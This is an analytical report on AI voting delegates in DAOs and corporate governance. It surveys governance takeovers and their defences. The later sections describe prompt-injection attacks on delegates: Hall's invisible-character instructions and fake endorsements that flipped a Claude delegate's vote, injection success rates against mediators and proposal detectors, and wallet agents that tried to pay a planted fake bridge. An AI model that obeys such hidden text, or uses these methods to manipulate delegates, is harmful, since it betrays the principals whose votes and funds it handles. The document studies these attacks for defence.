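Limits based on trust between people offer another defence. In the network that Zhang and colleagues describe, each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others. If honest participants have only two links to an attacker's accounts, each with a limit of 10, the attacker can use at most 20 units of trust, whether there are five fake accounts or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues use this to limit payments, but an earlier system called SumUp applied the same idea to votes. But newcomers start with almost no influence, and attackers have a reason to befriend honest members, which agents could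 do patiently and at scale.

### Making a sold vote impossible to prove

Buyers can pay for votes even when every voter is a real person. In 2019, Buterin proposed a defence called Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which is meant to give blockchain votes the protection of a voting booth.

Suppose Dina registers to vote with a digital key, which she uses to sign her ballot. Before dealing with a vote buyer, she sends an encrypted message that replaces this key with a new one. She then encrypts the ballot the buyer wants, signs it with the old key and shows it to the buyer, who can see it arrive on the blockchain. After voting ends, an official called the coordinator decrypts all the messages. The old key no longer works, so the coordinator's program ignores the buyer's ballot and counts the one Dina signed with her new key. Without revealing the ballots, the coordinator publishes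 the totals and a mathematical proof that the program followed the rules.

The buyer cannot tell whether Dina had changed her key, so he cannot rely on her proof. However, voters must trust the coordinator, who cannot falsify the result but can read every ballot and could help buyers by telling them which voters had cheated them. Several coordinators could share the decryption key so that none of them could read the ballots alone, but this would make the system slower and more complicated to run.

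MACI also depends on Dina controlling her key. If secure hardware created the key and never let her change it, the buyer would know that the ballot counted. Hacking Distributed concludes that the only defence would be more secure hardware, to guarantee that voters had seen their own keys. A delegate that holds its principal's only key could create the same problem even if nobody meant to sell a vote, because whoever controlled the delegate could sell its votes. Principals would be safer if they could replace the key themselves without the delegate finding out.

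### Paying less when donors act together

Some funding rules accept that organisers cannot identify every fake or bribed donor, and limit what they can gain. Buterin's pairwise-bounded quadratic funding, also from 2019, starts from the fact that each pair of donors to a project adds 2 × √(c_i × c_j) to its match. For every pair, it adds up how much their donations overlap across all projects:

s_ij = the sum of √(c_i × c_j) over every project that both support.

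It then multiplies the pair's match on each project by

M / (M + s_ij),

where M is a limit that the organisers choose. The more two donors overlap, the less each shared donation earns, and no pair can draw more than 2 × M in total.

With M = $10, two people who share only one project and give it $1 each earn it $1.82 in matching funds instead of $2. Two accounts that each give $1,000 to the same project earn it $19.80 instead of $2,000. The rule is effective against a few accounts with a lot of money, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that they colluded. But it doesn't limit the number of pairs. A hundred fake accounts form 4,950 pairs and could still draw almost $99,000 if the pool were large enough, so the rule still needs an identity check.

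Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen proposed a way to use information about groups. In the simplest version of their cluster-based matching, organisers sort donors into clusters, using evidence such as shared memberships or similar past donations. They add up each cluster's donations before taking the square root:

F = (√C_1 + √C_2 + …)²,

where C_1 is the total from the first cluster, and so on. If 100 people in one cluster give $1 each, F is only $100 and the project gets no match. If they come from ten clusters of ten, F is $1,000, and if they are all in separate clusters, it is $10,000. Adding fake accounts to a cluster gains nothing beyond the money they donate. The rule rewards projects with support from different groups, but it gives whoever draws the clusters a great deal of power over the result.

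### Honest people who use the same assistant

Both rules treat similar donations as a warning sign, so they could penalise people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 people use the same assistant to donate, and it gives $1 from each person to each of the same ten projects. Each pair of donors has an overlap of $10, and the organisers put all 100 in one cluster because their donations are identical. The table compares the match for one of these ten projects with the match for a project that has 100 independent donors, who share no other project. It also includes a project backed by 100 fake accounts, which share only that project and make varied small donations elsewhere to look unrelated. Every donor gives the project $1, M is $10 and the pool pays the full match.

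| Who donates | Ordinary QF | Pairwise-bounded | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent people | $9,900 | $9,000 | $9,900 |
| 100 honest users of one assistant | $9,900 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 100 fake accounts that look unrelated | $9,900 | $9,000 | $9,900 |

The honest users lose half their match under the pairwise rule and all of it under the cluster rule, while the fake accounts do as well as independent people. Less careful attackers would do worse, but agents make it easy to be careful. The cluster rule is less harsh when other people also give, because some of the match returns. If ten independent people also gave $1 each, F would be (√100 + 10)², or $400. The assistant's 100 users would together add the same amount to the sum in parentheses as the ten independent people.

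The discount is reasonable if the assistant chose the ten projects by default, but not if each user told it they wanted to support a local clinic. The donation records would look the same in both cases.

Asking people to declare which assistant they use wouldn't solve the problem, because people who answered honestly would lose money for their projects. The companies that make assistants might also vary their users' donations at random so that the users no longer looked like a cluster. This would protect the match, but the donations would reflect what people wanted less accurately.

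A better test would be to ask a random sample of an assistant's users to choose projects themselves, without seeing the assistant's choices. If most picked the clinic, the organisers could restore the full match. This would take users some time, and it would work only after an identity check, because someone running fake accounts could answer for all of them.

Until organisers can run such tests, the pairwise rule seems safer than the cluster rule for groups that allow AI delegates, because it reduces the influence of similar donors gradually and does not require anyone to judge who belongs together. Clusters based on evidence of shared control or payment, such as accounts sending their matching money to the same person, are easier to justify than clusters based only on similar choices.

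## Takeovers of DAOs through their own voting rules

Fake identities and bought votes are most dangerous in DAOs where software carries out every proposal that passes, because whoever wins a single vote may be able to send the whole treasury to their own account.

In a governance attack, someone obtains voting power in ways the rules allow, such as buying tokens on the open market, and uses it to take value from the organisation. This is close to the definition in a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*. A code exploit requires no votes. In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million of ether from an early investment fund called The DAO by using a software flaw to repeat a withdrawal. Better code would have prevented that theft, but not a governance attack, in which the software works as designed.

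An attack is hard to distinguish from a legitimate majority's decision that others dislike. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), separates the two by who gets the money. The members of DigixDAO voted to close it and return its ether to all token holders in proportion to their holdings. This was not an attack, but it would have been one if the majority had kept everything.

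### When an attack pays

According to a16z crypto, a DAO is secure if an attacker would lose money after paying for the votes and for carrying out the attack. In symbols, an attack pays if

V > k × (p − r) + c,

where V is the value of everything the vote can take, k is the number of tokens the attacker needs, p is the price they pay per token, r is the price at which they can resell it, and c covers fees and other costs. The k tokens must outnumber the votes against the proposal and meet any quorum.

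Suppose a DAO has a million tokens worth $10 each and controls $2 million in other assets, which an attacker proposes to transfer to themselves. If holders of 5 per cent of the tokens vote against the proposal, the attacker needs just over 50,000 tokens to pass it. These cost about $500,000, so the attacker makes about $1.5 million even if the tokens become worthless afterwards. If holders of 40 per cent vote against it, the attacker needs more than 400,000 tokens, which cost about $4 million, and loses about $2 million if the tokens become worthless. The 5 per cent figure is realistic, since Feichtinger and colleagues found that on average about 5 per cent of a DAO's tokens took part in a vote.

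Buying that many tokens usually pushes up the price, which partly protects DAOs whose tokens are hard to buy. Borrowing them can be much cheaper, because the attacker pays only interest and doesn't lose money if the price falls. The cheapest way is a flash loan, which lends a huge sum without collateral as long as the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. If they don't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't risk losing the money. Higher turnout does little to protect a DAO if an attacker can borrow almost any number of votes for a few seconds.

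### Takeovers from 2020 to 2024

In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought about 30 per cent of the tokens of Steem, a blockchain for social networking. Token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run Steem, and these witnesses froze Sun's tokens when they learned of the purchase. The two sides then competed for votes to choose the witnesses. Sun enlisted major exchanges, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on more tokens and won control of the network. This is a less clear case of an attack than the ones that followed, because Sun took over an organisation rather than emptying its treasury.

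Build Finance lost about $470,000 in February 2022 because its members missed a proposal. On 9 February, someone proposed giving themselves the power to create new governance tokens. Members noticed, warned one another in a chat channel and voted the proposal down. The next day, the attacker moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. Nobody noticed this time, so the proposal passed. The attacker then created new tokens and sold them until the markets for them ran out of money.

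An attack on 17 April 2022 did about $182 million in damage to Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to keep a steady price. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after its submission. The attacker submitted a proposal, described it as a donation to Ukraine and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction, they took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, turned it into voting power, passed the proposal, withdrew Beanstalk's assets and repaid the loan. The attacker's profit was about $76 million.

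Beanstalk's members could not have found the theft by reading the proposal's code. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), the proposal pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet put the program that would carry out the theft. Beanstalk later required a group of people to approve transactions.

In May 2023, an attacker took over the DAO that governs Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The attacker copied a proposal that members had already accepted and, according to Neodyme, claimed in the description that the new one worked the same way. But the attacker had added a function that let the proposal's program delete itself. After members approved the proposal, the attacker deleted its program, put a malicious one at the same address and withdrew the DAO's governance tokens.

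Two attacks later that year targeted DAOs that few people were still watching. At Synthetify, an attacker submitted more than 20 harmless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would respond. Nobody else voted, so the attacker hid a theft in another proposal and took about $230,000.

At Indexed Finance, a founder's appeal brought out just enough votes to defeat the first attack, but a second attacker bought more tokens. The members had already started a vote to lock the funds away forever, and their proposal would take effect before the attacker's. Neither side wanted that, so the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

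Some attackers use their votes to collect rewards rather than to take the treasury. Curve and Balancer, two cryptocurrency exchanges, let token holders vote on which trading pools receive rewards. In November 2021, a project called Mochi Inu gained enough influence at Curve to increase the rewards for its own pool, until an emergency committee cut off those rewards. In 2022, a trader known as Humpy did the same at Balancer, building up votes and directing rewards to a pool they profited from.

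Humpy was also behind a proposal in July 2024 to move about $24 million of tokens from Compound, a lending service, to a product run by Humpy's group. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) traces how 29 wallets bought Compound tokens over the previous four months. Forum members suspected that the group held about 325,000 tokens, but it had more than 680,000. About 83 per cent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by roughly 52 to 48 per cent. Humpy later agreed to withdraw it in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders. Compound then appointed someone with the power to veto proposals.

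### What 28 incidents have in common

Feichtinger and colleagues searched academic papers, security audits, news reports and social media, and consulted experts. They found 28 incidents on four blockchains and sorted them into four categories by method.

| Category | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing | The attacker pays for votes without buying the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | The attacker buys, borrows or already holds enough tokens | 14 |
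| Human-computer interaction | Voters are misled, distracted or let down by the tools they use | 9 |
| Code and protocol vulnerability | The attacker exploits a flaw in the software | 9 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. Some incidents were accidents, such as a 2021 bug in the voting website Tally that turned some people's votes against proposals into votes in favour and went unnoticed for more than three months. The collection also cannot include undetected attacks, so the numbers are a poor guide to how common each method is.

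Security audits almost always looked for faulty code, so a DAO could pass one even if anyone could buy a majority of its votes for less than its treasury was worth.

The researchers also examined 26 DAOs for seven risk factors: low turnout, easily bought tokens, a large treasury, poorly chosen voting settings, concentrated ownership, uncertain code and unreliable ways to contact members. In March 2024, six of the DAOs had at least one account that held more tokens than the total registered for voting or assigned to a delegate. Such an account could have taken control by registering its tokens just before a vote. Ampleforth's treasury held other assets worth about five times as much as all the registered tokens.

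Measuring only the treasury can leave out the money attackers are after. Hifi Finance, a lending service, was one of the 26. The study found almost nothing in its treasury, but three accounts each held more tokens than everyone together had registered, and nobody could veto proposals. In October 2026, an attacker took control of Hifi in a last-minute vote and about $1 million moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). The money was collateral for loans. V in the condition for a profitable attack therefore has to include users' money that a vote can move.

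### The takeovers of 2026

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven successful takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, but other reports support its account of the largest takeover. The table includes three of the seven and two other attacks from 2026.

| Target | Cost of the votes | Amount taken |
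|---|---|---|
| Token of Power | Just over half of a supply of 16,384 tokens | $1.59 million |
| BonkDAO | About $4.4 million | About $20 million |
| BarnBridge | About $600 | About $777,000 |
| Neutron | $20,200 | $1.8 million |
| Term Finance | About $1,200 for one of six vaults | About $8.5 million from all six |

BonkDAO passed a proposal if holders of tokens equal to 1 per cent of the supply voted for it, and carried out passed proposals immediately. According to Halborn's *Explained*, an attacker hid a transfer from the treasury in a proposal presented as a reward for people who voted yes. The proposal was open for six days before the attacker approved it with newly bought tokens.

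Some people doubted that this was theft. In *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026), the entrepreneur Phil Fogel calls it a hostile takeover of an organisation that was worth less than its assets. The lawyer Patrick Quinn replies that company law would almost certainly cancel the same transaction by a shareholder, although it may be hard to show that a token holder has the same duties. Either way, it was a governance attack, because the buyer took everything and the other holders received nothing.

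Years before the attack, the owners of about 50 wallets had given BarnBridge permission to move their money, and they might not have known they were at risk. The attacker won a vote to replace the software that held this permission, then used the permission to empty the wallets.

Term Finance runs investment funds called vaults. Depositors could convert their shares in a vault into voting tokens, but almost nobody had. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) analyses a vault in which an attacker spent half an ether and received 0.485 of the 0.535 voting tokens in existence, or about 91 per cent. The rules required a majority and a minimum turnout, but defined turnout as a share of those 0.535 tokens, so one small holder could meet both conditions.

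Term also had a seven-day delay during which depositors could veto a decision, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). But a veto required depositors to take part, and BlockSec found that nobody else could cancel the proposal. Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that the proposal's first steps eliminated a separate delay meant to slow dangerous transactions.

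Neutron was a blockchain that was no longer in active development. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, an attacker won control of programs holding $9.5 million. Operators paused Neutron and the larger Cosmos Hub, which stopped the attacker from taking everything. The Cosmos Hub stayed offline for about a day.

Neither Blockaid nor BlockSec mentions AI agents in its account of the attacks. Blockchain records would not necessarily reveal an agent's involvement, since they show which account acted but not whether a person or a program chose the target. An agent could be good at finding targets, because DAOs publish the rules and token prices that an attacker needs.

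### Defences and their costs

**Snapshots and voting delays.** A snapshot counts the tokens people held at a set time before voting began. This stops people from voting with flash-loaned tokens, because they have to repay the loan before the vote. It also prevents newcomers from voting, and stops existing members from registering more tokens once they notice an attack. If the snapshot happens when someone submits a proposal, only the proposer knows when to hold extra tokens.

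A delay between the proposal and the snapshot gives everyone else time to prepare. In March 2024, this delay was about 44 hours at the exchange Uniswap but only one block, or about 12 seconds, at the Ethereum Name Service. A longer delay slows every decision, including urgent repairs. Beanstalk had its emergency procedure because it sometimes needed to act quickly. Snapshots also don't stop patient buyers, such as the group that spent four months accumulating Compound tokens.

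**Time-weighted votes.** Curve requires people to lock up their tokens for up to four years before they can vote. Their voting power is

votes = tokens × remaining years / 4,

so 100 tokens locked for four years carry 100 votes at first and 50 after two years. An attacker cannot lock up tokens from a flash loan and still repay it. Someone who buys tokens is still holding them when the price falls after the attack, which lowers r and raises the cost. However, Wango and colleagues point out that this favours established holders, whose interests may no longer match the DAO's, and offers little protection to a new DAO where nobody has held tokens for long. Locked tokens did not prevent the disputes over rewards at Curve either.

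If a DAO waits before carrying out a decision, people have time to stop it. The delay also slows legitimate decisions, and it is useless if nobody can cancel a decision or if the proposal itself can remove the delay, as happened at Term.

**Vetoes.** In 2022, Yam Finance's team saved a treasury of $3.1 million by cancelling a malicious proposal. In 2021, the developers of Venus, a lending service, cancelled a takeover proposal that voters had approved. The proposal's author had promised supporters $29 million in tokens. Both vetoes protected members, but a team with veto power can also overrule an honest majority, and an attacker may try to bribe the team.

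**Extending the vote.** Compound's defenders had little time to respond to votes cast in the last half hour. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* concludes that the attack would probably have failed if Compound had extended the vote, or had ended it with a period that accepted only votes against the proposal. Lido, a service for investing ether, has a final period in which people can only object or withdraw their support. This period slows every decision and favours keeping things as they are.

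BlockSec recommends a minimum number of votes that doesn't shrink when few people register. This would have made Term much more expensive to attack, but a DAO with few active voters might then be unable to pass anything.

DAOs can also limit what a vote can do, for instance by capping how much of the treasury one proposal can spend. This lowers V regardless of who votes, but members then need several votes, or another procedure, to make a large payment. Such a limit seems the best place to start for a DAO with low turnout, since it works even if nobody is paying attention.

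### Whether attentive delegates would have helped

AI delegates could make attacks more expensive by voting on behalf of people who would otherwise not vote. BonkDAO's attacker paid about $4.4 million for 1 per cent of the supply. If delegates holding about 4.5 per cent had voted no, winning would have cost about $20 million, as much as the treasury held, even if the token price had not risen. This assumes the attacker could not resell the tokens. The table gives a rough judgement of each main case.

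| Takeover | What the attack relied on | Would attentive delegates have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steem | Bought tokens and support from exchanges | Probably not, since both sides were already alert |
| Build Finance | Absent voters | Probably |
| Beanstalk | Borrowed votes and a disguised proposal | No |
| Balancer | Accumulated votes | Probably not |
| Tornado Cash | A disguised proposal | Only if they had examined the code |
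| Synthetify | Absent voters and a disguised proposal | Probably, if they had examined the code |
| Compound | Accumulated tokens and last-minute votes | Possibly, if they had voted whatever the tally |
| Token of Power | A bought majority and an instant decision | No |
| BonkDAO | Absent voters and a disguised proposal | Probably, if they had found the transfer |
| BarnBridge | Absent voters and a disguised proposal | Possibly, if they had examined the code |
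| Neutron | Cheap tokens in an inactive project | Possibly, if enough holders had kept delegates running |
| Term Finance | Unregistered voters | Only if they had registered in advance |

The strongest evidence that attention can stop an attack comes from Build Finance, whose members noticed and defeated one proposal but missed another, which passed. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a proposal almost identical to BonkDAO's that targeted a token issued through the Reserve platform. Voters defeated it within 24 hours of its discovery. Hypernative has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the monitoring service that Reserve used, but the example suggests that a good warning may be enough to stop an attack when people are ready to vote.

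One argument against giving every voter a delegate is that a single program could watch for suspicious proposals and alert a few large holders. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that the exchange Binance detected a threat to a $1.2 million treasury in this way, with less than 48 hours left. Delegates have an advantage when the large holders do not respond, because they can vote without waiting for a person.

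Agents like Event Horizon's could be especially useful for guarding abandoned DAOs because they keep voting even if their users have forgotten about them. However, someone has to keep paying for the agents, and a token holder may have little reason to pay once the tokens are nearly worthless. At BarnBridge, the people who lost money were users whose wallets were at risk, and they may not have had any votes.

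Whether a delegate helps prevent a takeover also depends on when it votes and how it chooses a side. A Compound delegate that voted only in close contests to save effort could have skipped the vote by making the same mistake as the forum members, who thought the attackers had half as many tokens as they really had. A delegate that always voted would not have needed that estimate. But one that tended to approve proposals, or to follow the side that was ahead, would have helped BonkDAO's attacker.

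At Term, a delegate that became active only when the attacker made the proposal would have been too late, because the snapshot had already happened. If one depositor in the vault that BlockSec analysed had converted about $1,200 worth of shares before the snapshot, their delegate could have blocked the proposal. The attacker could then have bought more, but the attack would have been harder.

The attack might have been profitable even with full turnout. Term's voting tokens came from shares in the same funds the attacker was stealing, so someone who deposited slightly more than everyone else combined could in principle have taken everyone's money and recovered their own. They would have needed far more capital and risked losing it if something went wrong, but delegates could not have outvoted them.

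**Borrowed and bought votes.** Beanstalk's attacker had borrowed enough votes for a two-thirds majority, so the other voters would have lost even if they had all been paying attention. At Token of Power, the attacker held more than half the supply and created, approved and carried out the proposal in a single transaction, so a delegate would have had no chance to vote or to ask its principal what to do.

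Delegates might still raise an alarm or use powers other than voting. Beanstalk's proposal pointed to a program that did not exist, which was suspicious enough to report during the one-day wait. At Indexed Finance, the first attacker sold their tokens before the vote ended and fell below the minimum needed to keep a proposal open. Anyone could then have cancelled the attacker's proposal, but nobody did. For a delegate that checked the rules, cancelling it would have been easier than persuading hundreds of people to vote.

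At Steem and Balancer, people noticed what was happening and disagreed about who should have power. Delegates might have represented more token holders in those disputes, but they could not have removed the votes that Sun and Humpy had acquired. Delegates could even have made votes easier to acquire if token holders had let them sell votes through a market.

**Disguised proposals.** A delegate that reads only a proposal's description, and not its code, is no safer than a person who does the same. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) compares the descriptions and code of 25,051 proposals. Its method flagged all 13 known malicious proposals, but also found that about 90 per cent of all proposals lacked a clear and consistent description. Flagging nine out of ten proposals at random would catch all 13 about a quarter of the time, so the result does not show that the method can tell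 an attack from careless writing.

Simulating the proposal and checking each action is more useful. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a DAO's past transactions to work out how it handles proposals, then simulate a new one from submission to execution. A language model looks for a passage in the proposal's description that justifies each action. If the description mentions only a software update but the simulation includes a payment to the proposer, the model should find no passage that justifies the payment. Another check rejects passages that are too vague or do not fit the proposal's stated purpose.

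The simulation worked for 89.3 per cent of the executed proposals. In tests, the detector found 98.3 per cent of the mismatches, and 81.7 per cent of the proposals it flagged had one. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, the researchers identified 69 as clearly malicious, though the projects had confirmed only nine. They classed another 475 as irresponsible, which suggests that many mismatches come from poor explanations rather than attempted theft.

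A delegate that voted no whenever the detector flagged a proposal would therefore block some honest ones. It would be better for the delegate to ask the proposer about the unexplained action and refer the vote to the principal if the answer was unsatisfactory. This takes time, so it would work in a six-day vote but not an instant one.

Attackers can also write proposals designed to evade the detector. The detector stopped about 80 per cent of attempts in tests where the attacker had realistic but incomplete knowledge of how it worked. If every delegate used the same detector, a proposal that got past it could fool all of them at once.

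A simulation alone may not be enough to expose a malicious proposal. In the Tornado Cash takeover, the approved program could have behaved normally in a simulation during the vote, because the attacker replaced it afterwards. To catch the attack, a delegate would have had to notice the added self-destruct function and recognise that different code could later appear at the same address. The DAO could have prevented this by recording a digital fingerprint of the code members approved and refusing to run anything that did not match it.

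## Steering delegates through the text of a proposal

The person who writes a proposal also writes much of what each delegate reads before voting. If certain words make a delegate more likely to vote yes, the author can include them. Checking the description against the proposal's code doesn't protect the delegate from this, because a description can be accurate and still manipulative.

A language model receives its principal's instructions and the proposal as parts of one long text. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), models cannot reliably tell the instructions they should follow from other material they read. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the material for the model to obey as an instruction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that such an attack can start during a harmless task, such as summarising a document, and change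 what the agent does later.

### How this differs from ordinary campaigning

Someone writing a proposal can hide instructions to an AI delegate in characters that do not appear on the screen. The delegate reads these instructions, but neither its principal nor the other side can see them. Campaigns aimed at people have no close equivalent. Campaigners tell people how to vote all the time, but they do it openly, so voters can ignore them and opponents can reply.

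People have long lied about who supports a measure. Some human readers may know that the supposed supporter opposes it, and they can warn the others. An AI delegate may rely on the false claim and vote within seconds, without telling anyone that the claim mattered.

An author can tune a proposal's wording to a model's habits without writing anything false, much as a campaign tests a slogan on a focus group. But other voters may react differently from the few people in a focus group, while an author who can use the same model as the delegates can privately try hundreds of versions on something very close to the actual voter.

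### Hall's test

JPMorgan's adoption of Proxy IQ prompted the political scientist Andrew Hall to build an AI delegate and attack it, as he describes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary of his views on how companies should be run. He values transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. For a difficult test, he chose a politically charged proposal from Microsoft's shareholders asking the company to report on how its AI might endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own.

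Hall next added a note in invisible characters. In it, he described the proposal as a simple request for transparency, invented support from large investors and proxy advisers, and instructed AI advisers to back it. The delegate switched its recommendation to yes. Hall attributes the switch to the invented endorsements, but the note also contained a direct instruction and appealed to his own preference for transparency. He would have had to test each part separately to know which one changed the recommendation.

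Hall based a second agent's instructions on the principles of the proxy adviser ISS. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes to the instructions noticeably affected this figure. Hall appears to have adjusted the instructions using the same 35 proposals, so the agent might agree with ISS less often on new ones.

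This time, Hall tried changes that anyone could see. The agent was easy to sway unless it was given the ISS principles, which made swaying it much harder. Even then, he changed its recommendation on a proposal asking Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed the proposal, and the agent had agreed that it strayed from governance into running the company. Hall added a section on how to evaluate the proposal, claiming that institutional investors considered the subject a priority and that major asset managers had publicly supported such ideas. The agent then recommended voting yes.

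This demonstration by a single author does not measure how often such attacks succeed. Hall writes that recent models often notice hidden text and object to it, but he does not say how many attempts failed. He also concedes that the extra section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. The most useful result may be that the agent with detailed voting principles was harder to sway, although the comparison was informal.

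### How often injected text works

Gudiño-Rosero measured attack success rates for mediators, which combine people's opinions into a group statement. The data came from a UK experiment in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on public policy. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one person's opinion with an injection and had seven small models write consensus statements for 62 questions. The analysis included only cases where the model had reflected the majority view before the attack.

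| Group statement before the attack | Direction of the attack | Statements that moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Towards agreement | 79.2% |
| Disagreement | Towards agreement | 58% |
| Unclear | Towards disagreement | 49.2% |
| Agreement | Towards disagreement | 35.3% |

Attacks that gave direct commands or claimed the group could never agree worked better than those that used emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. In nearly every model, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. This kind of weakness may therefore help one side more than the other, even if anyone can exploit it.

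Gudiño-Rosero tested defences on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. Without a defence, 57.9 per cent of its statements changed position after an attack. A filter caught 99.3 per cent of the injected texts and flagged no genuine opinions, but removing the flagged texts lowered that share only to 47.7 per cent. Almost no injected text was left, so most of the remaining errors must have had another cause, probably the small model's difficulty in counting who agreed. The 57.9 per cent may therefore overstate the effect of the injections. Summarising each opinion as a position with reasons lowered the share to 41.6 per cent, and training the model to count the positions before writing lowered it to 20.2 per cent. Together, these defences also changed about 15 per cent of statements when there was no attack.

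These rates do not carry over directly to delegates, which follow a principal's instructions rather than balance several people's opinions. But delegates would probably also be easiest to sway when their principals' views do not clearly settle the question.

Cai and colleagues tested whether injected instructions could fool their detector of disguised proposals. They added instructions to the descriptions of malicious proposals, and the most effective type made an unprotected version of the detector accept 60 per cent of them. When they marked the description as untrusted and told the model to treat it only as data, the success rate fell to 4 per cent. That is a large improvement for a simple change, but the 4 per cent was a single case, which implies a test of only about 25. The researchers also used four fixed types of attack, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might do better.

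Evidence on newer models is encouraging but thin. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each carried out ten tasks with a cryptocurrency wallet, six of which contained an injection. Most of the injections failed. Opus, for example, rejected a request in a governance post to transfer ownership. But both models tried to send money to a fake bridge (a service for moving funds between blockchains) that the researchers had planted in the documentation. Twelve injection attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

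Separate software that allowed payments only to approved destinations stopped the payment to the fake bridge. This kind of protection is less useful for voting because yes and no are both permitted votes, so the software cannot detect from the ballot alone that someone has manipulated the delegate.

### Persuasion without hidden instructions

Models can also change their position after an ordinary argument. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), AI persuaders talked with 8,913 people and with a simulated voter running on o4-mini. On average, they moved the simulated voter's opinion in the intended direction 76 per cent of the time, and people's opinions 51 per cent of the time. The study tested only one model as the voter, and that model is now old. Still, the result suggests a risk in having delegates question authors about unclear proposals, since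 each question would give the author another chance to persuade them.

The evidence from real DAO votes is about human voters. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026) studied 127,281 proposals from 2020 to 2023 on Snapshot, a voting platform for DAOs. They used language models to judge whether each proposal's text suggested how to vote. Depending on the model, 28 to 47 per cent of the texts did, almost always in favour of approval. According to GPT-4o's labels, approval won 77 per cent of the time when the text suggested it. This does not show that the wording influenced voters, because approval won more than seven times as often as rejection across all the proposals GPT-4o labelled.

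The author's own vote predicted the result much better than the order of the options did. The option the author chose received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than a similar option the author had not chosen, while being listed first rather than second added only 7.7 points. Among proposals where both the author and other people had voted, the author's advantage was 45.6 points, or 29.7 after the researchers removed the author's own votes. Other voters may have followed the author, but the author may also have known in advance what they wanted.

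A delegate that can see earlier votes could pick up the same cue. On proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first 54 per cent of the time. Balietti and colleagues suggest hiding the running tally where people may be following one another, and listing options in random order. These changes would help with AI delegates too, since list order affected the models' choices in the Zurich experiment on participatory budgeting.

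### When one wording moves many ballots

Suppose 1,000 principals are voting on a stadium, with 560 against it and 440 in favour. Half of each side use delegates that run on the same model. The stadium's backers find wording that switches a quarter of that model's 280 no votes to yes. Those 70 votes pass the stadium by 510 to 490. If the principals were spread evenly over ten models, switching a quarter of one model's no votes would move only 14 votes. To win, the backers would need wording that worked as well on five of the ten.

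Hall worries about a future in which three systems cast 80 per cent of shareholders' votes. Companies and activists would then study those three systems instead of trying to persuade millions of shareholders. He compares this to the way people came to write websites for search engines. Companies and activists would have a harder job if there were more models, but perhaps not much harder, because models often make the same mistakes and wording that works on one may work on others.

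Under quadratic voting, a proposal's author can gain votes without changing which side any delegate supports. The principal with 100 voice credits values a library at 6, a bus route at 3 and a car park at 2, so the best ballot gives the car park 2.9 votes. If the car park's proposal makes the project sound so urgent that the delegate values it at 4, the delegate gives it 5.1 votes. The principal loses only about 3 per cent of the benefit of voting, which would be very hard to notice, but the car park gets 79 per cent more votes. A thousand such delegates would give it about 2,260 extra votes.

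### Which defences help

Hidden text is probably the easiest problem to fix. Software can remove invisible characters before the model reads a proposal, or give the model only the text a person would see on the page. Marking the proposal as untrusted data adds some protection against visible instructions. These measures don't help against false claims or persuasive wording.

**Ignoring endorsements.** Hall recommends that delegates ignore claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what it would require. This might have prevented the change on the Disney proposal. But endorsements are useful to principals who want to follow a union or an investor they trust. Their delegates could ignore endorsements in the proposal and check the trusted organisation's own website instead. Ignoring endorsements also wouldn't stop direct commands, which worked better than invented experts in Gudiño-Rosero's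 tests.

Specific questions may help a delegate concentrate on substance. Cai and colleagues asked eight models whether proposals contained hidden or malicious actions, and the models found between 35 and 79 per cent of the bad ones. When the models used the detector's method of finding a passage to justify each action, they found between 83 and 99 per cent. Claude Fable 5 improved from 35 to 86 per cent. A delegate could similarly list what a proposal would change and compare each item with its principal's views, rather than forming an overall impression of the text.

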